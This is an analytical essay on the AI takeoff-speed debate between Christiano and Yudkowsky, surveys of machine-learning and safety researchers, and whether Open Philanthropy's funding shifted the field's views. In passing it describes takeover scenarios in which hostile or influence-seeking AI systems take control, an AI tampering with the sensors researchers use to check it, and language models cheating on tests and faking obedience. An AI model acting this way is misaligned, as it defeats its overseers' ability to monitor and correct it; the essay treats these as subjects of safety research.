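
### Christiano's argument

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration spread across many people. He argued for the second on the grounds that weaker systems come first and already have large effects. Many developers are competing to make AI as useful as possible, so somebody usually builds a slightly worse version of a powerful system before anyone builds the best one. He also assumed that the worse version would have almost as large an effect on the economy and on military power.

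Developers also have to make trade-offs, such as between a system's speed and the range of tasks it can do. Christiano expected the best available combinations to improve gradually, leaving few chances for one team to leap ahead.

Christiano didn't find the prospect of a gradual takeoff reassuring. Policymakers would have some warning and researchers could try different approaches to safety, but the takeoff might take only a few years. One reader suggested that a gradual takeoff could be more dangerous than an abrupt one, because a safe AI might have to compete with unsafe systems already in use. In an abrupt takeoff, it would only have to be capable enough to stop people from building an unsafe one. Christiano agreed that neither case was strictly easier.

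He thought the history of technology supported him, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures such jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a metric has been rising by 5 points a year and an invention adds 50 at once, the jump equals ten years of progress. Large jumps are extremely rare, and AI Impacts found no convincing reason to expect them more often in AI than in other technologies, though it considers the question open.

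The size of a jump also depends on what one measures. Nuclear weapons suddenly increased explosive power, but their effect on the war with Japan is less clear. Some historians argue that the Soviet invasion of Manchuria, the firebombing of Japanese cities and the naval blockade did at least as much to end the war.

The easiest part of Christiano's argument to doubt is that a slightly worse AI would have almost as large an effect. If a slightly worse AI would be much less useful, developers could make steady progress for years with little effect on the world, until one more small improvement had a very large effect.

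### The comparison with human evolution

Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains. If AI development follows the pattern Yudkowsky sees in human evolution, a company might build a system that is useless for science, then triple its computing power, adjust the design slightly and get one that outperforms every human scientist.

Christiano considered this the best argument for an abrupt takeoff but still thought it weak. He argued that evolution favoured animals that survived and reproduced, not ones that were good at technology, and that the enormous advantage groups of humans have over groups of chimpanzees was largely a side effect. AI developers will try to make every system useful, so an AI a little below human ability should be far more useful than a chimpanzee.

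A reader then asked about the mathematician John von Neumann, who was much better at technology than an average person even though their brains were about the same size. Christiano admitted that his reply was weaker here, because evolution had come closer to selecting humans for technical ability. He tried comparing the gap between an average person and von Neumann to making a car 50% faster, but found that 50% improvements in the land speed record had come about every eight years, more often than he expected. If computing advances ten times as fast as cars did, AI would cross that gap in less than a year. Christiano conceded that the example seemed to count against his view, though he doubted it proved much either way.

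The disagreement is partly about whether intelligence has a "secret sauce", an ingredient that makes a system vastly more capable once somebody finds it. Christiano saw no good reason to expect one. A reader suggested that a new algorithm could have a similar effect by making a previously impractical calculation easy. Christiano replied that his view would change considerably if such algorithms were common, but he knew of no example with a significant economic impact. The reader had come across such an algorithm in unpublished research, but it was probably not good enough for commercial use.

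### A threshold for self-improvement

Yudkowsky's side also expected AI to improve much faster once it could do AI research by itself. Christiano replied that a less capable AI would also improve itself, but more slowly, so the acceleration would start before AI could do all the research.

Both sides can find support in the same process. Suppose, for example, that AI does its share of the research instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace. If AI does half the work, the research takes half as long.

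| Share of research done by AI | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 0% | Normal |
| 50% | 2 times normal |
| 80% | 5 times normal |
| 90% | 10 times normal |
| 99% | 100 times normal |

If AI's share of research work rises by ten percentage points a year, research runs at twice its normal speed after five years and ten times after nine. Christiano could point to the years of visible acceleration, and Yudkowsky could reply that most of the acceleration comes in the tenth year, when people no longer limit the pace.

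In practice, a bottleneck such as computing power or the time experiments take would probably limit progress. *Why They Disagree* (2025) lists this among the arguments against a sudden takeover by AI. Specialised computing infrastructure takes years to build. Science already improves its own methods, but according to this argument it uses exponentially more resources to make steady, linear progress. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would rise as fast as optimisation power.

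Takeoff could be abrupt if someone discovered a powerful method on a small budget and then quickly ran it on far more hardware. People in the field call this an overhang, and Yudkowsky and Hanson had already discussed it in 2008. Christiano answered that somebody would train a weaker model first.

Self-improvement matters mainly after AI has reached roughly human ability. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, therefore distinguished the sudden emergence of human-level AI from explosive improvement afterwards. AI could take twenty years to reach human level gradually and then improve explosively within months. A researcher who expects this agrees with Christiano about the period before human-level AI and with Yudkowsky about the period after it.

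*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses world output over the last 10,000 years to illustrate how fast continuous progress can be. Output roughly follows a single accelerating curve, yet on the scale of millennia the industrial revolution seems sudden. A gradualist can therefore expect AI to bring a similar acceleration over years instead of decades.

### The 2021 debate

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay passage by passage, and the two then discussed it. They mostly agreed on how powerful a superintelligent system would be but disagreed about how much the world would change before anyone built one.

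Christiano claimed that a slower takeoff means faster progress, by which he meant that AI would have large effects well before superintelligence arrived. Yudkowsky called this wording disingenuous because gradualists usually expected more years to pass between 2021 and those effects. The two could agree that weak AI would matter before strong AI did and still disagree about when each would.

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a forecast that would test their general views, but they did disagree about how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Both thought it unlikely, with Christiano giving about an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. An OpenAI system achieved a gold-medal score in 2025. On this evidence, someone who had trusted the two men equally would now favor Yudkowsky's outlook by at least two to one.

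That is modest support, and the question was only indirectly about takeoff. An AI can become good at competition mathematics sooner than expected even if weaker systems were already changing the economy. *What just happened?* concludes that events have borne out Christiano's prediction of a much slower takeoff than Yudkowsky originally expected. That conclusion applies better to the approach to human-level AI than to Garfinkel's explosive aftermath, which would follow it.

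The debate ended without agreement. One critic of Christiano's essay thought even fully resolving it would have few implications for safety work, because Christiano's "gradual" takeoff was much faster than any mainstream view. Researchers who moved from Yudkowsky's view to Christiano's still expected AI to transform the world within a few years of becoming very capable.

### Surveys of machine-learning authors

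AI Impacts ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016 and 2022, according to its *FAQ*. Both surveys went to authors at two leading machine-learning conferences, most of whom did not work on AI safety.

Respondents rated how likely it was that an argument close to the idea of takeoff was broadly correct. The argument was that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Respondents also estimated the chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years, and within thirty, of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

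| | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% |
| Gave the explosion argument at least an "about even" chance | 51% | 54% |
| Median chance of vastly better machines within 2 years | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of vastly better machines within 30 years | 50% | 60% |

Machine-learning authors' views on rapid progress barely changed between 2016 and 2022, and if anything they became slightly more open to it. The share who gave the intelligence explosion argument at least a roughly even chance of being right was 51% in 2016 and 54% in 2022. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, so the difference could easily be random. In the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, a majority again gave the argument at least a roughly even chance.

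The respondents did not clearly take either side of the takeoff dispute. A 10% chance within two years means most considered a very abrupt takeoff unlikely. Yet about half took seriously a tenfold acceleration within five years, which is very fast even by Christiano's standards. The survey had no question about whether weaker systems would transform the world first, which is what Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

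Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* suggests that people who think the whole subject is silly may also have been less likely to answer the 2016 survey. If those people tend to expect slow progress, the survey makes machine-learning authors look more open to an intelligence explosion than they are.

### Surveys of safety researchers

Some safety researchers appear to have begun changing their views in 2018. Christiano posted a short version of his argument on LessWrong, and several readers commented that it had moved them toward expecting continuous progress. One had started with no view, and another had not realised how much change a "slow" takeoff involved. A different reader moved the other way, having expected someone as thoughtful as Christiano to make a more convincing case. These are only the readers who chose to comment.

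The best evidence of a wider change comes from a survey that Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett ran in August 2020 and published in 2021. They contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 (56%) replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, and to estimate the probabilities of different ways it could have happened.

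In one of the five scenarios, taken from Bostrom's book, a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of taking over the world. Two more came from a 2019 essay by Christiano. In the first, AI systems pursue easily measured goals that people don't really care about. In the second, many systems learn to seek influence and eventually take control. The last two scenarios were war and deliberate misuse. The median probability for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and "other scenarios" received 20%.

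By 2020, most respondents did not think Bostrom's scenario was the main danger, but their estimates varied widely. A quarter gave it 5% or less, a quarter gave it 20% or more, and at least one gave it 70% or more.

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett also found that 69% of respondents considered Bostrom's scenario less likely than they had in their first year in the field. Because these researchers changed their own views, the arrival of newcomers can't explain the shift. Most of the rival scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years, which suggests that much of the change happened after 2016.

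It is less certain that these researchers had changed their minds about takeoff. A researcher might at first give Bostrom's scenario 60% and war or misuse 40%. If she later decides that war and misuse are twice as likely as she had thought, the ratio becomes 60 to 80, and Bostrom's scenario falls to 43% even though she thinks it no less likely than before. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett similarly pointed out that respondents might only have come to think that other scenarios would happen first. The answers also relied on people remembering what they had believed years earlier.

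In May 2021, Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent a survey to about 117 researchers, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. The median answer was 20%. When he asked the same about AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted, the median was 30%. Neither question mentioned takeoff, and unwanted behaviour could cause a catastrophe slowly or suddenly.

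Bensinger's survey is still useful because he recorded where many respondents worked. On the second question, the mean answer was 80% at MIRI, about 21% at OpenAI, and about 28% among everyone who named an employer other than MIRI. This suggests that MIRI's staff differed sharply from other researchers about the danger from AI. But only five respondents said they worked at MIRI, and its staff had many reasons for pessimism besides expecting an abrupt takeoff.

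Only one of the 43 people who named an employer in the 2020 survey worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's. Bostrom's scenario might have scored higher in 2020 if more MIRI staff had replied. But MIRI accounted for only ten of the 277 researchers in the September 2022 headcount, so the 2020 sample was probably closer to the make-up of the field than Bensinger's.

The typical safety researcher probably moved away from Bostrom's scenario between about 2016 and 2020. Neither survey asked directly about Christiano's view of takeoff, so it is unknown how far researchers moved toward it.

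### Whether machine-learning training goes with a gradual view

The claim that funding changed the field's views assumes that people trained in machine learning tend to expect a gradual takeoff. A survey by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller, run between 2012 and 2014, offers some support for this assumption. They asked how likely superintelligence was to appear within two years and within thirty years of the first AI with roughly human abilities. The respondents included 29 of the 100 most-cited authors in AI, along with people from conferences on the philosophy of AI and on general AI.

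| Group | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Most-cited AI authors | 5% | 50% |
| All groups combined | 10% | 75% |

The leading AI authors expected slower progress after human-level AI, though the typical respondent also thought a two-year takeoff unlikely. According to Astral Codex Ten, people in philosophy of AI and other speculative fields gave about a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, while technical AI researchers gave about 7%. But few people in these groups were AI safety researchers, and many of the AI authors had trained before deep learning became the main approach.

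Researchers may also have been convinced by different kinds of argument. In March 2022 Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts about AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that machine-learning researchers preferred technical material by other machine-learning researchers to more philosophical writing. They might therefore have been less receptive to Bostrom's book, whatever they thought of its conclusion.

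More recent interviews are evidence against a simple link between researchers' training and their views. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including 11 who worked or had worked at leading AI companies and nine in academia. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth, while researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research. Since nearly all the interviewees studied AI, their training can't easily explain the difference.

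The interviewees offered other explanations. Some company staff said strong believers often left academia to work at the companies. Company staff also see recent progress firsthand, and their managers encourage them to discuss self-improvement. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said raising the subject could make a researcher look like a crackpot. Sceptics added that companies have a financial reason to exaggerate what their systems can do.

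Both groups had exceptions. A researcher at a leading company expected self-improvement to be "much more gradual" than people imagine, and a professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts or recommendations, so the sample was not random.

Of these surveys, only AI Impacts' repeated its takeoff-related questions in a later year, and it covered machine-learning authors in general. None of the surveys repeated a takeoff question with safety researchers or separated their answers by training or funder. The views of empirical and conceptual researchers therefore have to be inferred from where people worked.

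The latest survey of the field's leaders did not measure their views on takeoff speed. In February 2026, 59 people attending the Summit on Existential Security agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate was a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median respondent gave an even chance that by 2033 AI would be able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, but the survey did not ask how quickly AI would advance after that. Critics pointed out that the guest list favoured one part of the field and was too narrow to represent academic machine-learning researchers, MIRI and other groups.

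A pilot survey described by METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked about takeoff more directly. Eight forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records, estimated the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. The question is clear, but nobody seems to have asked it of safety researchers in 2015 or 2022, so the answers can't show whether safety researchers' views have changed.

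## Did the funding change the typical view?

By August 2020 most safety researchers thought Bostrom's abrupt scenario was less likely than they had when they entered the field. By 2022 most of the field worked on machine-learning systems, and Open Philanthropy had paid for part of the growth in that work. The funding could have changed the typical view by bringing in people who already expected gradual progress, or by changing the minds of people already in the field.

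### Splitting a change in opinion

Suppose a field consists of several groups. The change in its average opinion is exactly the sum of two parts:

change from membership = sum over groups of (change in the group's share × the group's average view)

change from changed minds = sum over groups of (the group's average share × change in the group's view)

"Average" here means the midpoint between the starting and final values. The following figures are invented to show how this works:

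| | Share at start | Share at end | Expect gradual takeoff at start | Expect gradual takeoff at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | 30% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Theorists | 70% | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Whole field | 100% | 100% | 42% | 71% |

Belief in gradual takeoff rises by 29 points, of which 14 come from changes in the field's membership and 15 from changed minds. The machine-learning researchers' share of the field grows by 40 points and their belief averages 75%, which adds 30 points. The theorists' share falls by 40 points and their belief averages 40%, which subtracts 16. Belief also rises within the two groups, by 10 and 20 points. Each group's share averages 50%, so these rises add 5 and 10 points.

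With two groups, the membership part is the change in share multiplied by the gap between the groups' average views. The share changed by 40 percentage points and the gap is 35 points, so the membership part is 14 points. If the gap were 10 points, the same change in membership would move the average by 4 points.

Theorists made up nearly all of the field in 2014, but only between a tenth and a little over a third of it in 2022. For every 10 points by which theorists' average view differed from everyone else's, that change would have moved the field's average by roughly six to nine points. The effect could have been large, but nobody measured how much the two groups disagreed.

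Grants explain only the part of the membership change that they caused. If half of that change in the example would have happened without them, they account for about 7 of the 29 points. Some of the 15 points attributed to "changed minds" may instead come from newcomers, because the average among machine-learning researchers rises if new ones are more gradualist than earlier ones. Funders can also change minds, so they could have caused some of those 15 points.

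The order of events helps to narrow down the explanations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2016 | Open Philanthropy's strategy post lists Christiano's approach among promising research problems |
| December 2016 | Open Philanthropy first supports AI Impacts |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy recommends $30 million for OpenAI |
| February 2018 | Christiano publishes his case for a gradual takeoff |
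| 2020 | Open Philanthropy's Ajeya Cotra estimates when transformative AI might arrive |
| August 2020 | Most surveyed safety researchers rate Bostrom's scenario as less likely than they did in their first year |
| 2021 | Redwood Research starts, and Open Philanthropy invites proposals on deep learning |
| January 2023 | Open Philanthropy's Tom Davidson publishes his report on takeoff speeds |

The survey came before Redwood, the series of robustness grants, the 2021 request for proposals and the FTX Future Fund, so people who entered the field through that funding cannot have caused a change that had already happened. Only the earlier grants could have caused it, and they supported few safety researchers. By the summer of 2020, for example, Open Philanthropy had chosen 25 doctoral fellows, only five of whom described safety research when they won their awards.

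### Selection of people

Funders can change who stays in a field even if they favour no particular kind of research. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth, an independent theorist, describes two imaginary computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who each join a training programme or get a short grant. Alice spends a few months on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. She learns why it is hard, realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides for a human judge. He produces small, tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him.

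It is easier to see that a researcher has results than to measure whether those results reduce the danger from AI. If funders reward visible progress, people working on tractable problems will gradually outnumber the rest. Wentworth believes that most of the field now works on easy problems that don't matter much, though he acknowledges that the same selection would occur if the easy problems were the right ones.

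He adds a psychological explanation. A newcomer named Carol notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors that researchers rely on to check its behaviour. She cannot see how to begin making such a system safe without trustworthy feedback, so she returns to an easier problem. She can justify the choice by saying that the easier problem is useful for near-term AI, or that near-term AI will solve the harder one. A grant would make this choice more comfortable, but Carol would have been just as drawn to the easier problem without it.

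A real group had an experience much like Alice's. In a comment on *What just happened?*, a member of a research group called ACS recalled that in early 2023 it had ideas for getting more out of existing language models. It didn't pursue them because they might speed up AI development, and instead studied the theory of agents made up of other agents. The group then had trouble retaining people and getting funding. The commenter thought it might have grown if it had pursued the more practical ideas. This is one person's account of events after 2022, but it shows how funding could reduce the number of theorists even when donors had nothing against theory.

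Wentworth's critics doubt that the field has gone wrong. One reviewer argued that what Wentworth calls searching where the light is good is often a sensible way to set priorities, because researchers should prefer problems they can solve. This reviewer also said that Wentworth had misjudged the technical background of people in the MATS training programme (formerly SERI MATS), and that most work in many fields is poor anyway. Another reviewer found Wentworth's account of recruitment insightful but thought researchers could also do excellent work by following their curiosity.

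Even if the model is right, it only describes selection by research topic. Christiano's group introduced Alice's problem, and debate belongs to the same family of ideas as Christiano's proposal for combining AI systems. Alice and Bob could easily have the same view of takeoff, and her departure would then leave the field's average view unchanged. Selection by topic would change the average only if people who expect an abrupt takeoff tend to choose problems like Alice's. They might, since someone who expects a sudden jump has less reason to value small results on today's systems, but Wentworth offers no evidence about researchers' beliefs.

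The timing also fits this explanation poorly. In 2024 Wentworth described effective altruism student clubs as the main way into the field over "the past few years". If the clubs became important only around 2021, they could have reinforced a gradualist majority but could not have caused the change that the 2020 survey found.

If grants had drawn researchers into new subjects, the money should usually have come before the research. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) finds no such regular pattern in 323 events from 2005 to June 2026. Money and published research rarely arrived together, and often one came years after the other. Interpretability attracted about 37 times as much research attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. That grant figure is probably too low, since it seems to leave out the interpretability projects from Open Philanthropy's 2021 request for proposals.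 It also would not include what companies spent on their own teams.

The *Genealogy* also traces the decline of theory. Foundations and strategy made up 67% of its events in 2005–2013 and 6% in 2024–2026, though the first figure is based on only nine events and the author collected recent events much more thoroughly. The author dates the turn to prosaic alignment to 2020 and 2021, and suggests that abstract theory stopped convincing donors once language models became important. But MIRI's leaders lost confidence in their newer research programme in 2020, while money was still plentiful. Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI that year.

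### Deference to the funder and its advisers

People might also adopt a view because influential members of their community hold it. In a 2024 study, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues examined this community's "epistemic culture", meaning the habits and institutions through which a group decides what it knows. They looked at how activities that build the community also produce and spread its ideas in four settings: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. Princeton's centre for information technology policy notes that members now work across the technology industry, academia and policy organisations, which helps their ideas spread.

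The study makes deference plausible, because a student can find career advice, a research problem, a grant and an audience in the same network, and may absorb its assumptions. But Ahmed and her colleagues analysed practices and did not measure individual beliefs before and after a grant. The same network could also spread belief in an abrupt takeoff, since their imaginary student begins by reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

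Yudkowsky made a more direct accusation in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025), inviting correction. He believed Open Philanthropy had expected human-level AI in about thirty years and had put the chance of AI ruining humanity's future below 10%. In his view, these mistaken beliefs determined what it funded and displaced better ones. He recalled its staff telling him that MIRI should fit its funding requests to roughly those premises. He also suspected that researchers understood, without being told, which opinions would please a funder.

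A former researcher at Russell's Berkeley centre, which Open Philanthropy supported, agreed that this was a fair summary of the funder's beliefs around 2020 but disagreed about their influence. He had once asked an Open Philanthropy employee for an opinion and was frustrated when the employee refused for fear that grantees would adapt their views to match. He agreed that many people deferred to Open Philanthropy, but thought they did so more because of its staff's reputation as good thinkers than because of its money. He also saw people defer a great deal to Yudkowsky for the same reason.

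Grantees could have learned what some Open Philanthropy staff thought about the dangers of AI from the 2021 request for proposals, or from conversations like those planned with Percy Liang.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post recalled a private talk in 2018 by about two people close to Open Philanthropy. The speakers took seriously the possibility that human-level AI would arrive soon, but insisted on confidentiality because they feared that saying so publicly would attract people to AI without making them worry about it. If this recollection is right, people who deferred to the funder's public statements were relying on an incomplete account of its advisers' views.

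Forecasting provides one test of whether people told Open Philanthropy what it wanted to hear. Yudkowsky suggested that professional forecasters had sensed which answers would please it. Another commenter compared their predictions of spending on the largest AI training runs with Cotra's. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Cotra expected a $1 billion training run by 2025. In 2022, a group of superforecasters expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million, and thought the figure would reach only $100 million by 2030. Forecasters copying the funder should have predicted much faster growth. Yudkowsky replied that they might have guessed which kind of disagreement the funder would welcome, but conceded that they might have made an honest mistake.

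Most of this dispute is about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, and the answers wouldn't settle how fast takeoff will be. Open Philanthropy said in 2024 that it had no institutional view on AI and that its staff and grantees often disagreed. Its early publications gave readers little reason to expect a gradual takeoff, since Karnofsky leaned toward expecting sudden progress in 2016. Deferring to Open Philanthropy's published position in those years probably wouldn't have moved someone toward the gradual view, as deferring to Christiano would have.

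### Research that Open Philanthropy paid for or wrote

Open Philanthropy could have influenced opinion by paying for arguments as well as people. The clearest example before 2018 is AI Impacts, which studied sudden jumps in technology. Open Philanthropy first supported the organisation in December 2016 and later renewed its support with $100,000 over two years. It paid the renewal grant through MIRI, even though several of MIRI's leading thinkers expected an abrupt takeoff.

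AI Impacts proposed to work on "strategic questions" about the risks, so there is no sign that the funder was paying for a particular answer. The grant may still have affected opinion, because historical evidence against sudden jumps gave gradualists something to cite besides Christiano's reasoning. At $50,000 a year, it was among the cheapest ways Open Philanthropy could have influenced the debate. But that influence would have come from the evidence, which anyone could reject if they found it weak.

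From 2020, Open Philanthropy's own staff wrote long reports on the future of AI. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, using comparisons with the human brain and biological evolution. A comment on Yudkowsky's post reproduces her main assumptions. Her six approaches gave typical requirements for 2020 of about 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ arithmetic operations. She assumed that better methods would halve these requirements every two to three and a half years, up to a limit, while cheaper computing and larger budgets would increase the computation developers could afford.

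Suppose a system needs 10³¹ operations and developers can afford 10²⁵, a million times fewer. If the requirement halves every three years, it falls about tenfold in a decade. If the number they can afford also grows a hundredfold per decade, the gap shrinks by a factor of a thousand every ten years and closes in twenty.

Cotra's calculation gives the date when training becomes affordable but not how fast AI improves afterwards, although steady trends of this kind may make AI progress seem predictable. It also leaves out the possibility that weaker AI systems would speed up research before transformative AI arrived, which is central to Christiano's idea of a gradual takeoff.

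People who used the report did not necessarily accept its conclusions. Cotra's median date was 2050. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and led the scenario *AI 2027*, changed the parameters he disagreed with in her spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. He considered his later work an extension of hers, though another commenter doubted this. If he is right, the funder's research helped someone reach a much more alarming forecast than Cotra's.

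Davidson's reports were closer to the takeoff dispute. In 2021 he studied whether AI could cause explosive economic growth. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the richest economies had grown by about 2% a year since 1900, and he found it plausible that growth could be ten times faster by 2100. That would be about 20% a year, roughly the rate in Christiano's test for a slow takeoff.

In his next report, he addressed takeoff directly by asking how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. The framework rests on the assumption that useful partial automation comes first, as Christiano expected. But the transition could take decades or months, so a reader could accept the framework and still expect a very fast takeoff.

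Davidson published the report about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Someone who did much of the engineering said in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post that the basic model existed by December 2021 and that the report was essentially finished before ChatGPT came out. Drafts could therefore have influenced colleagues and reviewers during 2022, but they came too late to explain the change of opinion that researchers reported in the August 2020 survey. Cotra's report appeared too close to that survey to explain much of the change either.

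### Christiano's arguments and the success of deep learning

Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind's safety team in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, gives the fullest account of how the field moved toward prosaic alignment. In *What just happened?*, he calls the shift a partial change of paradigm and describes Christiano's public writing as its main intellectual cause. Christiano's key essays included the 2018 essay on takeoff and a 2019 essay on how AI might gradually slip out of human control.

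The timing fits well, since Christiano published the first essay two and a half years before the survey. Some readers said at the time that it had changed their minds. He was developing his ideas before Open Philanthropy entered the field. He had been active on LessWrong since 2010 and was doing substantial alignment research by 2013. Open Philanthropy's strategy post of May 2016 listed his approach as a promising direction, which suggests that he influenced the funder before its money could have influenced him.

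Funding may still have helped his ideas spread. He won a grant in the 2015 competition, and he was working at OpenAI, which Open Philanthropy also funded, when he published the takeoff essay. A full-time position gives a researcher time to write and makes others more likely to pay attention. But his arguments were public, and readers didn't need a grant to judge them.

Ngo warns that he may give Christiano too much credit because Christiano wrote so much down. Amodei, another important source of the new approach, published little about his views. Around 2018 he circulated a long document arguing that larger models and more computing power would greatly advance AI, but he never released it. Ngo thinks the researcher Carl Shulman held similar views but didn't publish them until much later. Private conversations with such people could have changed opinions without leaving a record.

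Ngo also gives a reason for theory's decline that doesn't involve money. Christiano defended prosaic alignment against two groups. One thought researchers could do little until they knew what powerful AI would look like. The other, which included many people at MIRI, thought aligning AI built with known methods was probably infeasible. Ngo argues that this left out a third possibility, in which companies build AI with ordinary machine learning and researchers use a deeper theory of intelligence to make it safe. A donor who overlooked that possibility would see theory mainly as a bet on a different kind of AI. Dewey reasoned in much this way in 2017, when he lowered his estimate of how useful MIRI was because Christiano's approach might make MIRI's theory unnecessary.

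*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026), a critical reply to Ngo, quotes his view that Open Philanthropy and others, including himself, "pushed pretty hard for engagement with the ML ontology", meaning the concepts that machine-learning researchers use to describe AI. The reply argues instead that safety theorists attracted few recruits because they had arguments about future machines but almost no experimental results until language models began to cheat on tests and fake obedience, mostly after 2022. In science, a new set of concepts usually replaces an old one when an experiment can tell them apart. On this account, machine-learning researchers would have been hard to convert whatever Open Philanthropy did.

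Deep learning's success could also have persuaded people directly. As models grew larger, their performance improved fairly smoothly on many measures, which looks more like Christiano's story than like the discovery of a single missing ingredient. But people were slow to accept this evidence. Ngo recalls a 2019 talk at DeepMind in which the safety researcher Jan Leike argued, partly on these grounds, that human-level AI might be about six years away. Almost nobody there except the company's co-founder Shane Legg was sympathetic. The success of scaling therefore explains changes from 2020 on better than it explains the response to Christiano's essay in 2018.

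The authors surveyed at machine-learning conferences saw the same progress as safety researchers, yet their views on an intelligence explosion hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. If smooth scaling alone had been persuasive, they should have moved toward the gradual view too. Safety researchers may have followed the evidence more closely or already had a theory to test against it. The evidence is also ambiguous, because smooth progress makes a sudden jump less likely, but rapid progress makes it easier to imagine AI systems taking over AI research within a few years.

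### Company laboratories

Companies would have hired safety researchers to run experiments even without philanthropic funding. They had the largest models, and some of the research made those models more useful, which gave companies that sold access to them a reason to pay for it. OpenAI's researchers first used human feedback to teach simple behaviours in toy settings and later applied it to language models. As Ngo notes, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times larger without this training.

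Better models also made new experiments possible. In its first paper, Anthropic argued that safety research had been either narrow or speculative because researchers had no general, highly capable systems to study, and that language models now provided such systems. People who accepted that argument could move from theory to experiments without changing their view of takeoff.

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic employed about a fifth of the technical researchers in the 2022 headcount, enough for company hiring to affect the typical view. Philanthropy played some part through Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and FTX's investment in Anthropic. But Google owned DeepMind, and all three companies had much larger sources of money than safety grants.

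It is less clear that companies chose people trained in machine learning. Ngo recalls that DeepMind's technical safety team mainly hired people without traditional machine-learning backgrounds, because few machine-learning researchers wanted to work on human-level AI. Those recruits learned to do experiments after they joined. They would count as machine-learning researchers because of their employer and perhaps their methods, but their beliefs could have come from outside the field.

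Companies could also have changed which beliefs were respectable. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to build advanced AI but also needs a safety strategy. He consults two experts, pointedly named Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer thinks making AI safe is very difficult and incompatible with racing. Paul's views leave some room for racing, so the company adopts a distorted version of them and keeps going. In this story, the company makes Paul, a gradualist, prominent because his views are convenient, whatever their merits.

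Ngo thinks something similar happened at OpenAI. People treated the success of Christiano's predictions as support for the company's strategy, even though he privately opposed some of its choices, and he did not correct them in public. The commenter from ACS suggests that a career offering money and status could shift people's beliefs until the rewarding choice seems harmless or even helpful, and that people seldom decide to do harm for a reward. Philanthropic grants could have the same effect, though a company salary was usually a stronger temptation.

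Ngo is reporting partly on his own mistakes. He says that he joined OpenAI in large part for the prestige, and that he avoided doubting its chief executive, Sam Altman. His account is therefore informative about the pressures inside the companies. It is weaker evidence about how many colleagues thought as he did, because he reconstructs their motives years later and has since rejected the approach they were following.

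### Advisers who influenced both grants and opinion

Funding and opinion moved together, but the roles of Christiano and Amodei make it harder to infer that one caused the other. Both advised Open Philanthropy on its review of MIRI and then worked at OpenAI. They also helped develop the approach that many safety researchers adopted. If they persuaded the funder and the field separately, grants and beliefs would have changed together even if neither affected the other.

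This explanation fits the dates better than a purely financial one, because the advisers' influence on Open Philanthropy was already visible in 2015 and 2016. It also explains why the field's later views differed from the funder's stated ones. Open Philanthropy followed its advisers on which research looked promising but did not publicly adopt Christiano's view of takeoff, which researchers could have picked up from him.

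But the advisers' influence and the funder's money are hard to separate completely. Open Philanthropy gave its advisers unusual influence over who received support, and its trust in them may have raised their standing with people who wanted grants. Without the money, Christiano might have persuaded the same people more slowly or had fewer experimentalists to talk to.

Belief in gradual progress may also have led to the funding, by making experiments on current systems look worth paying for. Open Philanthropy's record gives this explanation little support for the early years, when the organization stressed scarce expertise and the chance that transformative AI would come soon. A reply to Yudkowsky's post, evidently by Karnofsky, says that from 2016 to 2022 he spent significant time planning for AI that might be only ten, five or even three years away. Scarce expertise and short timelines are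 reasons to work on existing methods whether or not takeoff is gradual.

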